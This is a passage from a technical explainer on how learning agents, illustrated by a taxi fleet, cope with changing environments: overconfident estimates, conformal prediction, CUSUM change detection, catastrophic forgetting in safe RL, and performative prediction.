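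Suppose the taxis have crossed a quieter junction 10,000 times and caused 10 hard brakes. The fleet's model assumes a fixed rate of harm and starts with next to no prior information, so its estimate is simply the share of crossings that led to harm, p = 0.1%. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/10,000), or about 0.03 percentage points. Then a freight depot opens next door, and the true rate jumps to 1%. After n more crossings, with harms arriving at the new rate, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of

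(10 + 0.01n) / (10,000 + n)

This reaches 0.5% when n = 8,000, after 80 more hard brakes:

| Crossings since the change | Harms since the change | Estimated rate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Distance to the true rate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10% | 0.03% | 28 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.18% | 0.04% | 20 |
| 8,000 | 80 | 0.50% | 0.05% | 9.5 |
| 90,000 | 900 | 0.91% | 0.03% | 3 |

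In a normal distribution, a value three standard deviations from the mean is rare. Here the true rate stays at least that far from the estimated mean for 90,000 crossings, while the stated uncertainty never exceeds about 0.05 percentage points. A safety margin of two or three standard deviations therefore gives an agent almost no protection.

More experience before the change makes this worse. The estimate moves halfway from the old rate to the new one only when the number of recorded crossings has doubled, which takes 10,000 more crossings here and would take a million more for a fleet with a million on file. A shorter window of data, as in the previous section, would make the estimate adjust faster but increase its random error.

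In the first 1,000 crossings after the change, the fixed-rate model predicts one hard brake and the fleet records ten. These data are enough to detect the change. A model that had allowed a one-in-10,000 chance of a jump to 1% at that moment would by then give the jump a probability of more than 99%. The fixed-rate model cannot represent a jump, so it treats the ten hard brakes as chance and averages them with all the earlier data.

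### Agreement among networks that are all wrong

An ensemble's disagreement depends on the input and on the networks' weights. On ice that the taxi cannot detect, the input is the same as on a dry day. If nobody has retrained the networks, they still predict about 12 metres and disagree by 0.14 metres, while the taxi needs 25 metres. They all learned from the same dry roads, so they are all wrong in the same way. The ensemble can flag a road that looks unfamiliar, such as gravel, but not one that looks familiar and responds differently.

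Some recent methods therefore measure the two separately. *TRIAGE* (2026), a method for robots, compares the ensemble's average prediction with the transition that follows, and sets its alarm threshold from 300 steps of normal operation. *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a term for shifts in the transition probabilities to its measure of epistemic uncertainty, because weather can make a surface more slippery after the agent has learned from old data. However, the taxi can compare its prediction with the outcome only after it has braked, whereas it can measure disagreement on gravel beforehand.

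In latent models, ensemble disagreement can also vanish during an imagined sequence of actions. Berger and colleagues trained ensembles of five predictors on top of such models for four simulated control tasks, then had the models predict 50 steps ahead without new images. Sequences that began in unfamiliar states tended to drift towards regions of the latent space that the training data covered well. There the predictors agreed again, although the predicted body positions were still far from the real ones. The models also predicted too much reward when the familiar regions had high rewards. In their comparison, disagreement was more useful in an ensemble that worked directly from body positions, because it grew as the predictions became unstable. Berger and colleagues treat their pictures of the drift as observations, not definitive findings.

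### Letting data age

A model can avoid some of this overconfidence by assuming from the start that the environment drifts. Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, let the unknown function change a little at every step:

fₜ₊₁ = √(1 − ε) fₜ + √ε gₜ₊₁

Each g is a fresh, independent draw from the original Gaussian process, and ε, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the function changes. The square roots keep the overall variance constant. The correlation between the function's values at times t and t′ is (1 − ε)^(|t − t′|/2), and the formulas for μ and σ² change only in that each covariance is multiplied by this factor. Bogunovic and colleagues applied the method to unknown reward functions, but the same factor works for a dynamics model.

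With ε = 0.01, the correlation halves in about 138 steps. The fraction of the prior variance removed by a noiseless observation of the same input is the square of the correlation, so an observation made 138 steps ago removes only a quarter. A model that assumes a fixed function would remove all of the variance, because it would treat the old observation as exact knowledge of the current value.

Suppose the agent repeats one action at every step, and the noise variance equals the prior variance. After n observations, the fixed model's epistemic variance is 1/(n + 1) of the prior variance, which is about 0.01% for n = 10,000. In the ageing model, the variance for the next step settles at 10% of the prior variance, the same as in the fixed model after nine observations, however long the agent continues. If the agent then stops trying the action, the variance climbs back to 77% of the prior variance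 within 138 steps. A fleet that avoids crossing at once during winter would therefore start spring with a highly uncertain estimate of the risk of doing so.

Bogunovic and colleagues compared this gradual forgetting with an algorithm that discards all its data at regular intervals. Gradual forgetting did better on synthetic and real data, and both methods did much better than treating all data as current. They proved that the regret of any algorithm in this setting must grow at least in proportion to Tε.

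The theory assumes that the agent knows ε and that the function drifts at a steady pace. *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization of the Thermodynamic Variational Objective* (2020) uses the same time factor but learns the forgetting parameter from the data. However, if the road changes little for a year and then ices over in one night, a value of ε that suits the year is far too small for that night. The variance also still doesn't depend on the outcomes, so an unexpected 25-metre stop doesn't change it.

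### How small errors grow over a plan

A taxi usually has to predict many steps ahead, and each prediction starts from the previous one. If each prediction has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that 50 in a row are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

The same reasoning gives a bound on how wrong the total value of a plan can be. Let e be the largest one-step error, meaning the largest difference between the probability that the model gives to any set of next states and the true probability. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. We can pair the model's simulated trips with real ones so that they part at any given step with probability at most e. After t steps they have parted with probability at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ, which is no more than te. The reward expected at that point can be wrong by at most the same amount, and adding up H steps gives

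|V_model − V_true| ≤ e·H(H − 1)/2

For a fixed horizon of H = 50 and e = 0.01, the error bound is 12.25 out of a possible total of 50. With discounting and no fixed end, the bound is γe/(1 − γ)². Researchers call such bounds simulation lemmas.

The bound is much more worrying when applied to a cost of up to 1 per step, because the taxis' limit on expected cost was only 0.01. To guarantee that a 50-step prediction of that cost is off by no more than 0.005, the one-step error would have to be below about four in a million. This is a worst case, and real errors partly cancel out, but a model that predicts single steps well may still predict a rare harm poorly.

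The environment can also enlarge or shrink errors. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) gives a formula in which the final error is the initial misreading of the state plus a new error at each step, each multiplied by stability factors for the steps that follow. Suppose every step adds an error of the same size and multiplies earlier errors by L. After 50 steps, the total is just under 10 one-step errors for L = 0.9, exactly 50 for L = 1, and about 1,160 for L = 1.1. A taxi that keeps correcting its lane position is like the L = 0.9 case, while a skid on ice is closer to L = 1.1. A change in conditions can therefore make one-step predictions worse and also increase how much each error adds to the final one.

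Agents limit the damage by carrying out only the first part of a plan and then planning again from the state they observe. This removes errors about where the taxi is now, but each new plan still depends on predictions of where the taxi will be later. Replanning also cannot prevent a harm that is already unavoidable by the time it becomes visible.

### Correcting prediction intervals with feedback

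Conformal prediction estimates uncertainty from past prediction errors, rather than calculating it from assumptions as the models above do. In the basic version, the fleet records the size of each past error, takes the 90th percentile, and uses that as the margin on either side of the next prediction. If past and future data are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information, the interval contains the outcome about 90% of the time, however poor the model is. This guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes, because data from before and after the change are not exchangeable.

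Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the interval but adjust the percentile after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate. The interval at time t uses the 1 − αₜ percentile of past errors, and errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The step size η (γ in the paper) sets how strongly the method reacts. With α at 10% and the paper's step size of 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and each success raises αₜ by 0.0005. The two effects balance when one prediction in ten misses.

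Gibbs and Candès prove that, for any sequence of data whatsoever, the average miss rate over T steps satisfies

|(1/T) Σ errₜ − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + η) / (Tη)

The proof is short. When αₜ falls below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, and when αₜ rises above 1, the interval is empty and must miss. So αₜ always stays between −η and 1 + η. Its net change is η times the difference between the number of misses allowed and the number that occurred. Because the net change is bounded, that difference is too.

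For α = α₁ = 0.1 and η = 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/T. Over 10,000 predictions, the miss rate can differ from 10% by at most 1.8 percentage points. Over 1,000 predictions it can differ by up to 18.1 points, so the guarantee allows 281 misses where the target is 100. The guarantee is therefore weak over short periods, and it limits only the average miss rate. If the intervals missed 5% of outcomes on dry days and 55% on icy ones, and one day in ten was icy, the long-run rate would be exactly 10%. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also calls this a weaker guarantee, because it covers only the average over the stream of data.

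If the recorded errors all come from dry roads and never exceed 3 metres, but every stop on the first icy morning is 13 metres longer than predicted, no percentile of the old errors is large enough. Starting from αₜ = 0.1, the intervals miss 23 times in a row before αₜ drops below zero and the interval becomes infinite. An infinite interval always contains the true stopping distance, but it doesn't help a taxi decide when to brake. If the fleet never added icy stops to its record of errors, the method could keep meeting its 10% target by alternating between infinite intervals and misses. Gibbs and Candès accordingly refit their models on recent data in their experiments.

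Another result applies to individual moments, when change is small and the process has settled into a stable pattern. In the ideal case, if the best value of αₜ moves by 0.0001 per step on average, the best step size is about 0.014. The typical gap between the true miss rate at a given moment and the target is then at most about 12 percentage points, which is larger than the 10% target itself.

In practice the method did better than these bounds guarantee. Gibbs and Candès tested it on the volatility of share prices and on the 2020 US presidential vote in about 3,000 counties, which reported one time zone after another. Intervals with a fixed percentile fell well short of 90% coverage for shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, and for the vote at each change of time zone. Coverage of the adaptive intervals stayed about as close to 90% as it would if each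 interval independently had a 90% chance of containing the true value. These coverage figures are averages over 300 to 500 predictions, so they can hide a short run of misses.

The method also depends on observing the outcome after every prediction. A forecaster eventually sees the share price or vote count whatever they do, but a taxi that waits doesn't observe what would have happened if it had crossed at once. The method can therefore correct predictions only for actions that the agent still takes.

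### Recent tests under changed conditions

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) systematically tested learned dynamics models, or world models, under altered conditions. In one simulated task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. One model's plans succeeded in 50.8% of trials under normal conditions, but in 6% after the background colour changed and in between 12% and 26% after changes to the colour, size or shape of the agent or the block. Most of these changes affected the scene's appearance more than its dynamics. The size of the prediction errors also hardly distinguished successful plans from failed ones, so an operator can't rely on a low average error as evidence of good plans.

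*AnyGoal* (2026) changes only the goal. A model that learned from demonstrations of pushing a block performed poorly when the task was to move around it. Each state and each action was familiar by itself, but the demonstrations had covered only some combinations of states and actions. A safe agent has the same problem when it must do something unusual to avoid harm, such as swerving where it would normally brake.

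Models can even mispredict the effects of actions in the environment they learned from. Vakalis trained three world models on a simulated running robot. The robot's current speed could be read from their latent states, but their predictions of how a change in the motor commands would affect that speed five steps later were worse than predicting no effect. The predicted change in the latent state as a whole closely resembled the real one, so a general accuracy check would not have revealed the fault. Five models of another design did not have the fault in this severe form. Vakalis also found that disagreement within an ensemble ranked errors correctly only near the training data.

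*JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of changed dynamics. They trained latent models on four simulated control tasks, then altered the dynamics in eight ways, such as rotating the direction of the agent's movements or delaying its commands. The frozen models scored 0.267 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's method keeps updating the part of the model that predicts the next latent state, using the transitions the agent observes. The best average score during 500 episodes of updating was 0.678, and prediction error fell by 83%. On six of the eight changes, the method came close to, or slightly surpassed, a model trained on 3,000 episodes under the new dynamics. Keeping the updates from one episode to the next was essential. In a separate comparison, a version that reset the model after each episode reached 0.289, against 0.729 for one that did not.

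A model can thus recover from a lasting change if the agent's mistakes in the meantime are tolerable. But 500 episodes took 25,000 to 150,000 actions, and the agent chose the early ones with a model that was still largely wrong. The experiments set no limit on harm, and the model predicts a single state without estimating its uncertainty.

The method also had an advantage in this set-up that a deployed agent would lack. The method's store of recent transitions was empty when the new dynamics began, so it never had to separate old data from new. Zhang and colleagues did not test a second change or a return to the original dynamics. After a second change, the store would contain transitions from both periods. Because the method samples them uniformly, it would average over both periods, much as the fixed-rate model averaged over the junction before and after the depot opened.

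## Detecting a change and adapting to it

An agent that keeps learning through a change averages data from two environments unless it can tell which data still apply. The fixed-rate model did this when the freight depot opened and the risk of a hard brake jumped from 0.1% to 1%. A separate test can check for such a jump and raise an alarm. The agent then has to decide what to do with its old data and policy.

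### Adding up the evidence

The best-known test of this kind is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It needs two probability distributions for the outcome x of a decision, f₀ for the conditions so far and f₁ for the conditions after the change. Each outcome contributes its log-likelihood ratio, ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), which is positive if the outcome is more probable after the change and negative if it is more probable before. The test keeps a running sum and sets it to zero whenever it would become negative:

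Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln(f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)))

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

At the depot junction, a hard brake adds ln(1%/0.1%), or 2.30, to the sum, and an uneventful crossing subtracts 0.009. About 254 uneventful crossings cancel one hard brake. At the old rate, hard brakes are 1,000 crossings apart on average, so the sum usually returns to zero between them. At the new rate, they are 100 crossings apart on average, and the sum grows by about 1.4 from one to the next.

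Without the reset, the 10,000 crossings before the depot opened would have pushed the sum down to −67. Bringing it back to zero would then have taken about 4,800 crossings at the new rate, with 48 hard brakes. The fixed-rate estimate was so slow because a long quiet history outweighed recent events, and the reset prevents this.

### The price of an alarm

Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms less frequent but delays detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a stream of measurements whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th measurement. With the threshold b set to 2, the alarm came 60 measurements after the change, but with b set to 1 there was a false alarm at the 112th measurement.

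While nothing changes, the average time to a false alarm is at least eᵇ decisions, a bound given in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019). An operator who wants at least γ decisions between false alarms can therefore set b = ln γ. After a change, the sum grows on average by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old distributions:

D(f₁‖f₀) = Σₓ f₁(x) ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x))

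This is zero if the distributions are identical, and it increases as they become easier to tell apart. The average detection delay is roughly the threshold divided by the growth per decision:

delay ≈ ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀)

For the depot, D is 0.0141. One false alarm per million crossings gives a threshold of 13.8, so the alarm comes about 980 crossings after the change, when about ten people have had to brake hard. The same false-alarm rate gives these delays for other changes:

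| What the test monitors | Rate before and after | Average delay (crossings) | Harm before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard brakes | 0.1% → 1% | 980 | 10 hard brakes |
| Collisions | 0.01% → 0.1% | 9,800 | 10 collisions |
| Hard brakes | 0.1% → 0.2% | 36,000 | 71 hard brakes |

The delay for collisions is ten times longer, but about ten harmful events again occur before the alarm. When a small risk rises by a factor r, the expected number of harmful events before the alarm is about ln γ/(ln r − 1 + 1/r), which doesn't depend on how rare the harm was to begin with. For a given r, the test requires about the same number of events as evidence, whether they are hard brakes or fatal crashes. A doubling of the risk takes far more events to detect than a much larger increase, because each event is weaker evidence of a change.

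Accepting more false alarms shortens the delay modestly, because the delay depends only on the logarithm of γ. A hundred times as many false alarms would cut the delay at the depot by a third, to about 650 crossings.

Setting b = ln γ is more cautious than necessary, though. For the depot, it would put false alarms about 300 million crossings apart. A threshold of about 8 is enough for one false alarm per million crossings, and it shortens the average delay to about 570 crossings, or about six hard brakes. The delay cannot be made much shorter at that false alarm rate because, according to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), CUSUM has the smallest worst-case average delay of all tests whose false alarms are at least as far apart on average. A fleet that learns about the depot only from hard brakes must therefore expect about six of them before it detects the change.

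### Evidence that comes before the harm

The fleet can detect the change sooner by counting near misses. Suppose a taxi records a near miss whenever the gap to another car shrinks below one second, and near misses are ten times as common as hard brakes both before and after the depot opens. Their rate then jumps from 1% to 10%, and D rises to 0.144. With the same threshold of 13.8, the alarm comes after about 96 crossings, when about one person has had to brake hard. Like the earlier estimates from near misses, this relies on a stable ratio between near misses and harm.

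Continuous measurements can reveal a change even sooner, without anyone having to be harmed. For a normal distribution whose mean shifts while its standard deviation σ stays the same, D is the squared shift divided by 2σ². Stopping distances on an ordinary road had a standard deviation of half a metre. If worn asphalt lengthens them by half a metre, D is 0.5 and the alarm takes about 28 stops. If ice lengthens them from 12 metres to 25, D is 338 and one stop is enough.

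An agent with a dynamics model can apply the same test to everything it observes, as in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021). The agent keeps an ensemble of neural networks for each set of conditions, or context, that it has met. After every step, it takes the probability that each ensemble gave to the actual next state and reward, compares it with the probability from the ensemble in use, and updates that context's CUSUM. The alarm threshold was 100, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 10⁻⁴³ per step. Even with this high threshold, the alarm came only a few steps after a joint failed on a simulated running robot, because the complete next state contains so much evidence.

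The figure of 10⁻⁴³ is valid only if the ensembles' probabilities are exact, but they are estimates, and an overconfident ensemble would make ordinary noise look like a change. In each new context, Alegre and colleagues therefore start the test only after a warm-up period, whose length depends on how much the networks still disagree. They consider some warm-up unavoidable, but a second change during it would not trigger an alarm.

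### When nobody knows the new rate

CUSUM also needs f₁, which an operator rarely knows in advance. Suppose the test at the depot assumes a new rate of 1%, but the real one is 0.3%. The sum grows on average only if the true rate is above 0.39%, so it keeps drifting back to zero even though the risk has tripled. Only a chance cluster of hard brakes can set off the alarm.

At each step, the generalised likelihood ratio test estimates the new distribution by finding the parameter that best fits the data, then calculates the sum for that parameter (*Quickest Change Detection*, 2012). *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, reports that such a test still achieves the best possible delay to a first approximation when false alarms are very rare. But Xie and colleagues point out that the agent generally can't compute the new value of the statistic from the previous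 one. It has to go back over old data at every step, so practical versions use only a recent window.

The fleet could instead average the likelihood over several possible new rates. If it gives equal weight to ten rates, one of which is the true 1%, the evidence for that rate may have to be ten times as strong to set off the alarm. That would add ln 10 to the threshold and increase the delay from 980 crossings to at most about 1,150.

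Alegre and colleagues handle unknown contexts with an extra sum that, in effect, rises when the current ensemble's prediction is off by more than δ standard deviations and falls when it is off by less. The designer chooses δ as the smallest change worth detecting. In their experiment, a headwind altered the robot's movement so little that the agent kept using its default model and lost little reward. This result is less reassuring for a safe agent, because a change that barely affects the typical next state can still make a rare harm ten times as likely, as in the depot example.

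### What to do with old data and old policies

The simplest response to an alarm is to discard everything the agent has learned and start again. MASTER, the algorithm that Wei and Luo introduced in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (2021), restarts when its rewards are far above or below the range it forecast. Since these reward checks can't trigger a restart in runs of practical length, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. Gerogiannis and colleagues found that, in simulated decision problems with a single state, agents that restarted after a change-detection alarm consistently did better than both MASTER and agents that restarted at random.

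The agent needs many tests in problems with many states. DARLING, the more recent algorithm by Gerogiannis and colleagues, monitors the reward for every combination of state, action and time step, and the probability of each possible next state. With 100 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode, this requires 202,000 tests. If an agent with that many CUSUM tests divided its permitted false alarms evenly among them, the threshold for each could rise by as much as 12, which would nearly double the delay at the depot.

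Restarting makes sense only if the old data are useless and it is acceptable for the agent to try harmful actions again. After a false alarm, the agent would repeat those actions needlessly, so false alarms also reduce safety.

CUSUM allows a less wasteful restart, because the last moment at which the sum was zero is an estimate of when the change happened. The fleet can keep everything it has recorded since then, which in the depot example is up to about 980 crossings with ten hard brakes. On the day of the alarm, it would already have an estimate of about 1%, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 percentage points. (The estimate tends to be slightly too high, because it takes a run of hard brakes to set off the alarm, but this errs on the safe side.)

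Other methods adapt without any alarm. A sliding window of 2,700 crossings moves halfway to the new rate after 1,350 crossings and all the way after 2,700. An exponentially weighted average lets old data fade gradually:

Zₙ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)Zₙ₋₁

Here xₙ is 1 for a hard brake and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.001, this average moves halfway to a new rate after about 690 crossings. Both methods rely on conditions changing little within the span of their memory, so they underestimate the risk when it rises suddenly. Their estimates are also noisy when nothing changes. At the old rate of 0.1%, the typical error is about 61% of the true rate for the window and 71% for the weighted average.

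If conditions recur, an agent can store a model and a policy for each context and switch back when it recognises one. Some of these methods require the number of contexts to be set in advance. Alegre and colleagues' agent adds a new context whenever none of its existing models fits. When the running robot first met a new context, its reward dropped while it learned a new model. When a similar context returned later, it soon performed almost as well as possible. In another test, after an initial training period, the contexts changed every 25 steps. The agent's total reward stayed close to that of an ideal agent that identified each change immediately and already had the best policy for every context.

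When the context is new, however, that agent starts with a copy of its policy for the previous conditions, so a robot whose joint has just failed at first moves as if the joint still worked. The experiments set no limit on the harm the agent could cause. A taxi fleet could use the same scheme only if it had something safer to do while it adapted.

An improvement also takes longer to detect than a deterioration, because the absence of a rare event is weak evidence. If the depot closes and the risk falls from 1% back to 0.1%, D is only 0.0067, and the same threshold gives a delay of about 2,050 crossings, roughly twice the delay for the rise.

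All these responses come after the environment has changed. Tomashevskiy contrasts such reactive methods with models that predict the next conditions, as a fleet might predict the next cold spell. Such prediction assumes that the changes follow a pattern that will continue. It would be reasonable for the fleet to act more readily on forecasts of danger than on forecasts of safety, because wrongly expecting danger loses some time, while wrongly expecting safety leads to hard braking. Tomashevskiy also describes a method for change that is slow but unpredictable, which assumes a limit on how far the dynamics can have moved and plans for the worst case within that limit.

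Tomashevskiy requires safe adaptation to restore performance quickly and to keep satisfying the safety constraints in the meantime. CUSUM alone can't meet the second condition, because the agent follows its old policy until the alarm. The operator could reduce the harm by adding a lower threshold that triggers a milder response. With a threshold of 6.9, the taxis would start waiting for wider gaps after about 490 crossings and five hard brakes, and would do so needlessly only about once in 300,000 crossings. While the taxis are waiting for wider gaps, the fleet would need other evidence, such as stopping distances, to confirm the change.

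### Why a network forgets, and how to slow it down

An agent that uses one neural network for all conditions is also prone to catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of performance on an earlier task after training on a new one. The network uses the same weights for every task, so an update that helps with the new task can undo what the network learned for the old one. For example, a robot that learned to stay below a speed limit with four legs may have to relearn how to do so after a period with two.

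Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes it costly to change the weights that mattered most before. After the agent finishes task A, it saves its weights θ*_A and estimates the importance Fᵢ of each. While it learns the next task, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

where L_B is the ordinary training loss on the new task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the agent's actions with respect to weight i. It is large if a small change in that weight would noticeably alter what the agent does. With λ = 13, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.26 to the loss if Fᵢ = 4 but only 0.00065 if Fᵢ = 0.01. The network therefore learns the new task mostly with weights that the old one hardly used.

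### A test of safety and memory together

Coursey and colleagues tested whether this helps agents that also have to respect a safety limit, using three simulated environments. In the first, HalfCheetah, the running robot mentioned earlier, lost and regained its front or back leg over eight periods and incurred a cost when it exceeded 3.2 metres per second. In the second, a four-legged robot called Ant lost two legs at a time and had a lower speed limit. In the third, a robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, and then do all three again, with two million steps for each. A coffee mug stood between the arm and its goal, and the cost was the mug's tilt in degrees.

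They compared eight methods. PPO, a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps, ignores cost. CPO restricts each update so that the expected cost stays within a limit. PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID subtract a weighted cost from the objective and adjust the weight according to how far the cost is from the limit. PPO+EWC adds the penalty on changing important network weights, and experience replay mixes stored and new experience in equal parts.

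The paper introduces the other two methods. Safe EWC combines EWC with a modified reward, r − 5c, where r is the original reward and c is the cost. CF-EWC leaves the reward unchanged but gives less importance to weights that mattered in high-cost situations, so that the network can forget unsafe behavior more easily.

Forgetting in the results is the reward an agent had lost when a task returned, divided by the range of rewards over which it had learned. The figures are averages over five random seeds and all tasks, with standard deviations for the costs:

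| Method | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: forgetting | HalfCheetah: cost | Mug: success | Mug: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 | 89% | 112,210 ± 245,724 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 ± 110 | 85% | 68,818 ± 92,071 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 ± 453 | 12% | 55,758 ± 97,359 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 ± 281 | 1% | 18,057 ± 20,716 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 ± 3,476 | 88% | 130,253 ± 207,225 |
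| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 ± 1,182 | ran out of memory | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 ± 452 | 14% | 25,014 ± 23,110 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 ± 3,417 | 79% | 126,259 ± 251,985 |

On HalfCheetah, CPO reduced the cost by more than 90% compared with PPO but forgot the most of all eight methods. Safe EWC had the lowest average cost and forgot much less than CPO. But its average cost was only about 100 lower than CPO's, with a standard deviation of 452, so five seeds are too few to determine which of the two is safer overall. Safe EWC had about half of CPO's cost with the robot intact (433 against 832), but a higher cost with the front leg missing (359 ± 613 against 39 ± 39).

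PPO incurred about 90% of its cost while the robot was intact, because a damaged robot seldom runs fast enough to break the speed limit. A low cost in this environment can therefore mean that the robot runs poorly. Experience replay, for example, had a fairly low cost mainly because it barely learned to run.

The experiment also doesn't show that EWC helped Safe EWC remember. PPO and PPO+EWC had the same forgetting score on HalfCheetah, 0.242, and the score fell to 0.180 only with the modified reward, which Coursey and colleagues did not test without EWC. When they moved the cost penalty from the reward to the training loss, the cost rose back to 6,423. They suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms in the loss. But this version's reward, forgetting and cost equal those of PPO+EWC to the last digit, which suggests that the penalty had no effect. A recorded cost doesn't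 change with the network's weights, so adding it to the loss doesn't change the direction in which training moves them.

The clearest result in favour of Safe EWC comes from Ant, where it had a cost of 312 ± 66, compared with 886 ± 86 for CPO and 801 ± 83 for CPPO-PID. The three methods' rewards were within 1% of each other. Part of the difference in cost may arise because the experimenters allowed CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID a cost of up to 25, whereas the reward for Safe EWC penalised every violation.

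In the mug environment, Safe EWC cut the average cost to about a third of CPO's, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO, and never learned to close the drawer. An arm that completes few tasks has fewer chances to knock over a mug. The tilt penalty was probably too strong for this environment, because a mug lying on its side is tilted 90 degrees, which subtracts 450 from the reward at every step. The costs also varied widely, and for PPO the standard deviation was more than twice the mean.

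The experimenters signalled each change, so no method was delayed by having to detect it. This helped the EWC methods most, since they save their weights and calculate each weight's importance at the end of each task. If they relied on a change detector instead, they would save the weights after the network had already started to adapt. A false alarm would add an unnecessary penalty and make the network harder to change. Coursey and colleagues leave the effect of imperfect detection to future work.

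Even with this help, all the methods examined closely committed more violations at the start of a new task, although the limits had not changed. CPO's violations jumped when the arm switched from the tap to the button, and again when the same task returned later. The agents had learned movements that respected the limit under particular conditions, and after a switch they needed different movements to do so.

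## When the agent's own decisions change the environment

An alarm can show that conditions have changed, but not whether the fleet's own driving changed them. If the driving did, every correction to the policy changes the environment again. People, competitors and equipment can all respond to a policy. For example, when taxis start to pull out into small gaps, other drivers may learn to close those gaps, which makes the same manoeuvre more dangerous. The fleet's old records don't show this response because they were collected when the taxis still waited for larger gaps.

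Most consequences of an action change the state but leave the dynamics, p(s′|s,a), the same. When a taxi brakes, it slows down and then needs less room to stop. Speed is part of the state, so the dynamics model already predicts this effect. But the habits of other drivers, like the ice that the sensors miss, are not part of the state. Even if the fleet could measure those habits, it would still need data on how they respond to a policy it has never used.

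*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar et al., 2023) illustrates what happens when an agent overlooks its own influence on the environment. In its toy example, a robot does a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10, but running wears out its motors and lowers all later rewards. Suppose each day of running lowers them by 1%. Over 100 days, a robot that always runs earns a total reward of about 634, while one that always walks earns 800. Yet on any given day, running gives a 25% higher reward than walking, so an agent that attributes the wear to outside causes keeps running and makes the damage worse.

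### How retraining can settle on the wrong policy

Let x be the share of junctions at which the taxis cross assertively, without waiting for a wide gap. Suppose an assertive crossing makes somebody brake hard with probability a + b·x, where a = 0.2% and b = 3%. The term b·x represents the response of other drivers. For simplicity, assume that waiting is harmless and that the taxis visit all junctions equally often.

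The fleet has so far crossed assertively at 10% of junctions, and its measured harm rate is 0.5%. This estimate is correct, and more data from the same policy would confirm it. But if the fleet crossed assertively at 90% of junctions, the rate would be 2.9%, almost six times as high.

Suppose also that crossing assertively saves between 0 and 1 minute, spread evenly over the junctions, and that the operator counts each hard brake as 20 lost minutes. If the harm rate is h, an assertive crossing is worthwhile wherever it saves more than 20h minutes, which is at a share 1 − 20h of junctions. With h = 0.5%, this share is 90%. The fleet expects 4.5 hard brakes per 1,000 arrivals from the new policy, well within the limit of 10 used earlier, but it causes 26. It then estimates the harm rate again and chooses a new x. Each round follows the rule

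x_next = 1 − 20(a + b·x) = 0.96 − 0.6x

| Policy | Share of junctions crossed assertively | Harm rate per assertive crossing | Hard brakes per 1,000 arrivals | Net time saved per arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 5.1 s |
| After 1 round | 90% | 2.9% | 26.1 | −1.6 s |
| After 2 rounds | 42% | 1.5% | 6.1 | 12.5 s |
| After 3 rounds | 71% | 2.3% | 16.5 | 7.7 s |
| Where retraining settles | 60% | 2.0% | 12.0 | 10.8 s |
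| Best policy | 44% | 1.5% | 6.6 | 12.6 s |

The net time saved is x − x²/2 minutes from faster crossings minus 20x(a + b·x) minutes for hard brakes. Retraining settles at x = 60%, where it saves less time than the best policy, causes nearly twice as many hard brakes and exceeds the limit. At that point, the least useful assertive crossing saves 0.4 minutes, which exactly offsets its own 2% risk of a hard brake. But each additional assertive crossing also makes other drivers slightly more defensive everywhere else, and the fleet's calculation leaves out this harm.

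### When retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of this problem. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Suppose a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data after the model goes into use, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on a data point z. A stable model is the best one for the environment it induces:

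θ_stable minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_stable)

An optimal model is the best once its own effects count:

θ_optimal minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ)

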